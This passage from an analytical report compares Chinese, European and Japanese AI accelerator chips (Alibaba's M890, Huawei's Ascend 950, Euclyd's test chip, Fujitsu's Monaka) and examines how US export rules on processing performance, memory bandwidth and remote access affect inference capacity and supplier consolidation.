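| Alibaba Zhenwu M890 | In cloud service since August | Unconfirmed | 144 GB of HBM3 | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | In commercial use | SMIC, for the Ascend series | About 4 TB/s | Over 160 on an earlier Ascend system |
| DeepSeek's chip | Reported plan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Euclyd's chip | Test chip running | Samsung, for the test chip | Custom, unproven | One, in the lab |
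| Fujitsu Monaka | Planned for fiscal 2027 | TSMC, as planned | DDR5, as planned | Unconfirmed |

### Alibaba's Zhenwu M890

T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit, unveiled the M890 on 20 May 2026. Peddie (2026) wrote in *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* that the chip "already has 560,000 units out the door". But TrendForce gives 560,000 as the total shipments of all Zhenwu chips up to 20 May. The research firm IDC put T-Head's 2025 shipments at about 265,000, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), so nearly half of the 560,000 probably shipped before 2026. In September, Peddie (2026) correctly applied the number to the whole Zhenwu family in *Alibaba builds its own AI stack*.

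There is better evidence that customers use the M890. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Makes Its M890 AI Supernode Available in China* (2026) reports that Alibaba began renting out groups of 64 linked M890s in August, and that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were already running on them. The roll-out wasn't finished by 19 November. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that day that the full launch would come before the end of the year.

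Alibaba designed the 64-chip group, which has 9.2 TB of HBM, for models with up to 10 trillion weights. A 10-trillion-weight model takes 5 TB at 4 bits per weight, leaving 4.2 TB for caches, but at 8 bits it takes 10 TB and doesn't fit. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, fits easily at either precision. A buyer would also need the M890's memory bandwidth to estimate how fast Qwen3.8-Max could reply.

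Wang (2026) reports in *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* that T-Head open-sourced its software in July. That should help outside developers adapt their models. Supply is a bigger problem. Wu has said that supply constraints limit Alibaba's expansion, and Peddie lists HBM, packaging and manufacturing among the factors that determine how many chips Chinese companies can deploy. The M890's successor, the V900, has 216 GB of memory but won't be on sale until the first quarter of 2027.

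### Huawei's Ascend 950

Huawei sells its current Ascend chip, the 950, in "supernodes", groups of cards that work as one machine. At its September conference, Huawei said that the 950 supernode had entered large-scale commercial use and that more than 1,000 supernodes had been installed. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) applies this figure to the 950, while 华尔街见闻 applies it to Ascend supernodes in general. The general reading is more likely, because a thousand of the 1,024-card machines that Huawei showed in July would contain over a million cards, and Huawei shipped only 812,000 AI cards of all kinds in China in 2025.

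Huawei rates the 1,024-card machine at one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) for 8-bit numbers. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the next chip's bandwidth as 9.6 TB/s, 2.4 times the 950's, which implies 4 TB/s for the 950. The table compares Huawei's machine with one Nvidia rack.

| | 1,024 Ascend 950s | 72 Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 1,000 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
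| Memory bandwidth | 4,100 TB/s | 1,380 TB/s |
| Critical intensity | 244 | 911 |

Huawei's machine has a lower peak arithmetic speed than a single Nvidia rack but three times the memory bandwidth, so comparing peak speeds would greatly understate what it can do in decode. However, it needs 14 times as many chips. The full version puts 8,192 cards in 160 cabinets, so 1,024 cards would fill about 20. The customer has to find space and power for those cabinets, and spreading a model over more chips adds delays on the links between them.

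SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend series. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes SMIC's yields, the share of working chips on each wafer, as poor for its 7-nanometre-class processes. SemiAnalysis took apart a chip from SMIC's newer process and found that the process matches the transistor density of TSMC's N6 but is more complex and less efficient. Huawei can therefore have its chips made in China, but each working chip takes more effort to produce than it would at TSMC.

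HBM may be harder to replace. Zuhair reports in *China's CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* that Chinese chip companies had relied for years on HBM bought before the export controls. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has since begun risk production of HBM3E, making early batches before the process is fully proven. Notebookcheck puts this about two generations behind the Korean makers.

Models are less of an obstacle. Huawei's cloud business said in April 2025 that it had adapted more than 160 outside models, including DeepSeek's, to its Ascend service. This shows that the models run on Ascend, but not how fast they run.

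JPR is right that Huawei brought its roadmap forward. The Ascend 960DT, for decode and training, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. But 董 reports that the air-cooled 960 supernodes will go on sale only in the third quarter, and the liquid-cooled ones in the fourth. A customer who needs a complete system will therefore wait at least six months longer than the chip's date suggests. Peddie (2026) also notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admits supply can't keep up with demand.

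### DeepSeek, Euclyd and Fujitsu

JPR writes only that DeepSeek "moved toward its own inference chip", which could mean anything from hiring engineers to testing silicon. None of the four questions has a firm answer yet. According to an unconfirmed headline linked from HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026), DeepSeek is buying 160,000 Huawei chips. If that is true, the purchase equals about a fifth of Huawei's 2025 shipments in China, and DeepSeek matters much more for now as a customer than as a supplier.

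Euclyd's test chip is a European design manufactured by Samsung. Full production isn't due until 2028, so JPR's statement that Europe "is building its own stack" describes an aim, at least for Euclyd.

Monaka is a general-purpose Arm processor for servers. Before 2026, Fujitsu planned to have TSMC make it and to pair it with ordinary DDR5 memory. Fujitsu then wouldn't have to compete for HBM, but DDR5 modules are no faster than the LPDDR5 modules discussed earlier, so it would take hundreds to match one Rubin's bandwidth. Monaka therefore can't replace an accelerator for fast decode with large models. JPR's phrase "taking Monaka global" describes a sales effort and doesn't show that foreign customers have received any of the chips.

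### The export rules in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules that matter most here. It measures a chip's arithmetic by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits per number

A Rubin performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 140,000.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, lets officials consider applications to export chips to China case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Officials refuse applications for faster chips by default. An independent US laboratory must test qualifying chips, and a supplier's shipments of a product to China and Macau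 can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers.

BIS confirmed on 31 May that its licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in another country.

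Since December 2024, the United States has also restricted sales of separate high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks to China. The control is based on the memory's bandwidth per square millimetre, so it restricts the part that Chinese designers find hardest to replace.

**Remote use.** Renting computing power abroad was another way round the rules until 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million across linked data centres. Data centres that already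 provided this much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US companies that meet reporting conditions. It also leaves Chinese designers fewer ways to have advanced chips made in foreign factories, which could affect DeepSeek's plans if it wanted TSMC or Samsung to make its chip.

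### What the limits do to memory-bound work

January's rule limits memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic, and the earlier calculations with DeepSeek-V4-Flash show why both matter. With 375 long conversations, a chip with Rubin's memory but a TPP just under 21,000, or 15% of Rubin's arithmetic, would need 5.7 milliseconds per step for arithmetic and 9.0 to read from memory. The slower memory reads would determine its speed, so it would decode as fast as a Rubin. A limit on arithmetic alone would have let officials consider allowing its sale to China.

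With bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, the same step would take about 26 milliseconds, which is nearly three times as long but still within the coding assistant's limit of 50 milliseconds per output token. The rule does not limit memory capacity, although exporters have to report it. So the bandwidth limit mainly prevents very fast replies. For services at ordinary speed, the cap on how many chips a supplier may send is probably the tighter restriction.

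November's threshold counts only arithmetic, so the amount of decode it allows varies widely by chip. The table shows how much decode a data centre could provide without exceeding a TPP of 12 million.

| Chip | Number allowed | Combined bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 85 | 1,630 TB/s |
| A chip just under both January limits | 571 | 3,710 TB/s |

One 72-GPU Rubin rack stays below the threshold and two exceed it. A data centre using the slower chips could have 2.3 times as much memory bandwidth, and so perhaps decode more tokens in total, but it would need nearly seven times as many chips. BIS says it mainly wants to hinder the training of advanced models. A threshold based on arithmetic suits that aim, since training is usually limited by compute, but it is a poor measure of how many users a data centre can serve.

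Huawei's plans also limit what the January rule can achieve. At 9.6 TB/s, the 960DT would have 48% more bandwidth than any US chip eligible for case-by-case review. Chinese operators will have less reason to want the permitted US chips for decode if Huawei can make the 960DT in large numbers, but those chips will remain attractive if HBM limits its production.

### Delayed consolidation or separate consolidations

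National chip programmes may delay consolidation by keeping small suppliers in business. Denglin, a Chinese maker of low-power inference chips, fits this reading well. Blackwood (2026), in *Denglin advances Hong Kong IPO plans*, reports that Denglin sold 10,344 processors in the first four months of 2026 and has less than 1% of its market. Its business depends partly on customers who need chips that qualify for domestic procurement.

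Denglin plans to raise $300–400 million by listing its shares. It spent about $36 million on research and development in 2025, so the money could pay for eight to 11 years of development at that rate, though its planned HBM products will cost more to develop. Enflame's listing also gave it money to stay independent. Neither case proves that the company would fail without protection, and Denglin made a small adjusted profit in those four months. But investors may be more patient with suppliers whose customers have a political reason to buy from them.

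The other reading is that each region will consolidate separately. IDC's 2025 figures give some support to this reading for China, where customers received about 4 million AI accelerator cards.

| Supplier | Cards | Share of all cards | Share of Chinese makers' cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | – |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 49% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | 16% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | 7% |
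| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 7% |

Among Chinese makers alone, the sum of the squared shares is at least 2,770, which is highly concentrated by the US standard. If export rules removed Nvidia and the Chinese makers kept their relative shares, Huawei would supply about half the market. However, card counts don't measure computing power. Denglin's chips, for example, sell for an average of about $2,430 and can't do the work of a large accelerator.

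Alibaba's plans support both readings. Wu expects most of the company's new AI chips to come from T-Head after 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). That would take a very large customer away from other suppliers. But he also said that Alibaba would buy more kinds of chips for inference, including from other Chinese makers, which could keep some of them in business. Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that T-Head has applied to list separately but will remain an Alibaba subsidiary, so the listing won't create a new independent supplier.

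The two readings are compatible because one concerns the number of suppliers and the other their shares of sales. China already seems to have many suppliers, with a few dominating sales. A single year's figures can't show whether the leaders' share is rising, and Euclyd and Fujitsu haven't yet delivered enough chips to support either reading for Europe or Japan.

Separate regional markets would make JPR's worldwide count even less useful to a buyer. Suppose an open world market supported six data-centre suppliers. If the United States, China and Europe each kept four of their own instead, the count would double to 12, but a buyer restricted to one region would have only four to choose from.

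Annual shipment data by region would help show which effect is stronger. If protection mainly delays consolidation, small Chinese suppliers should hold their share until the money from their listings runs out or foreign chips become easier to buy, and then disappear. If China is consolidating separately, Huawei and T-Head should take a growing share of Chinese makers' sales, and smaller suppliers should start to leave the market even while export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out.
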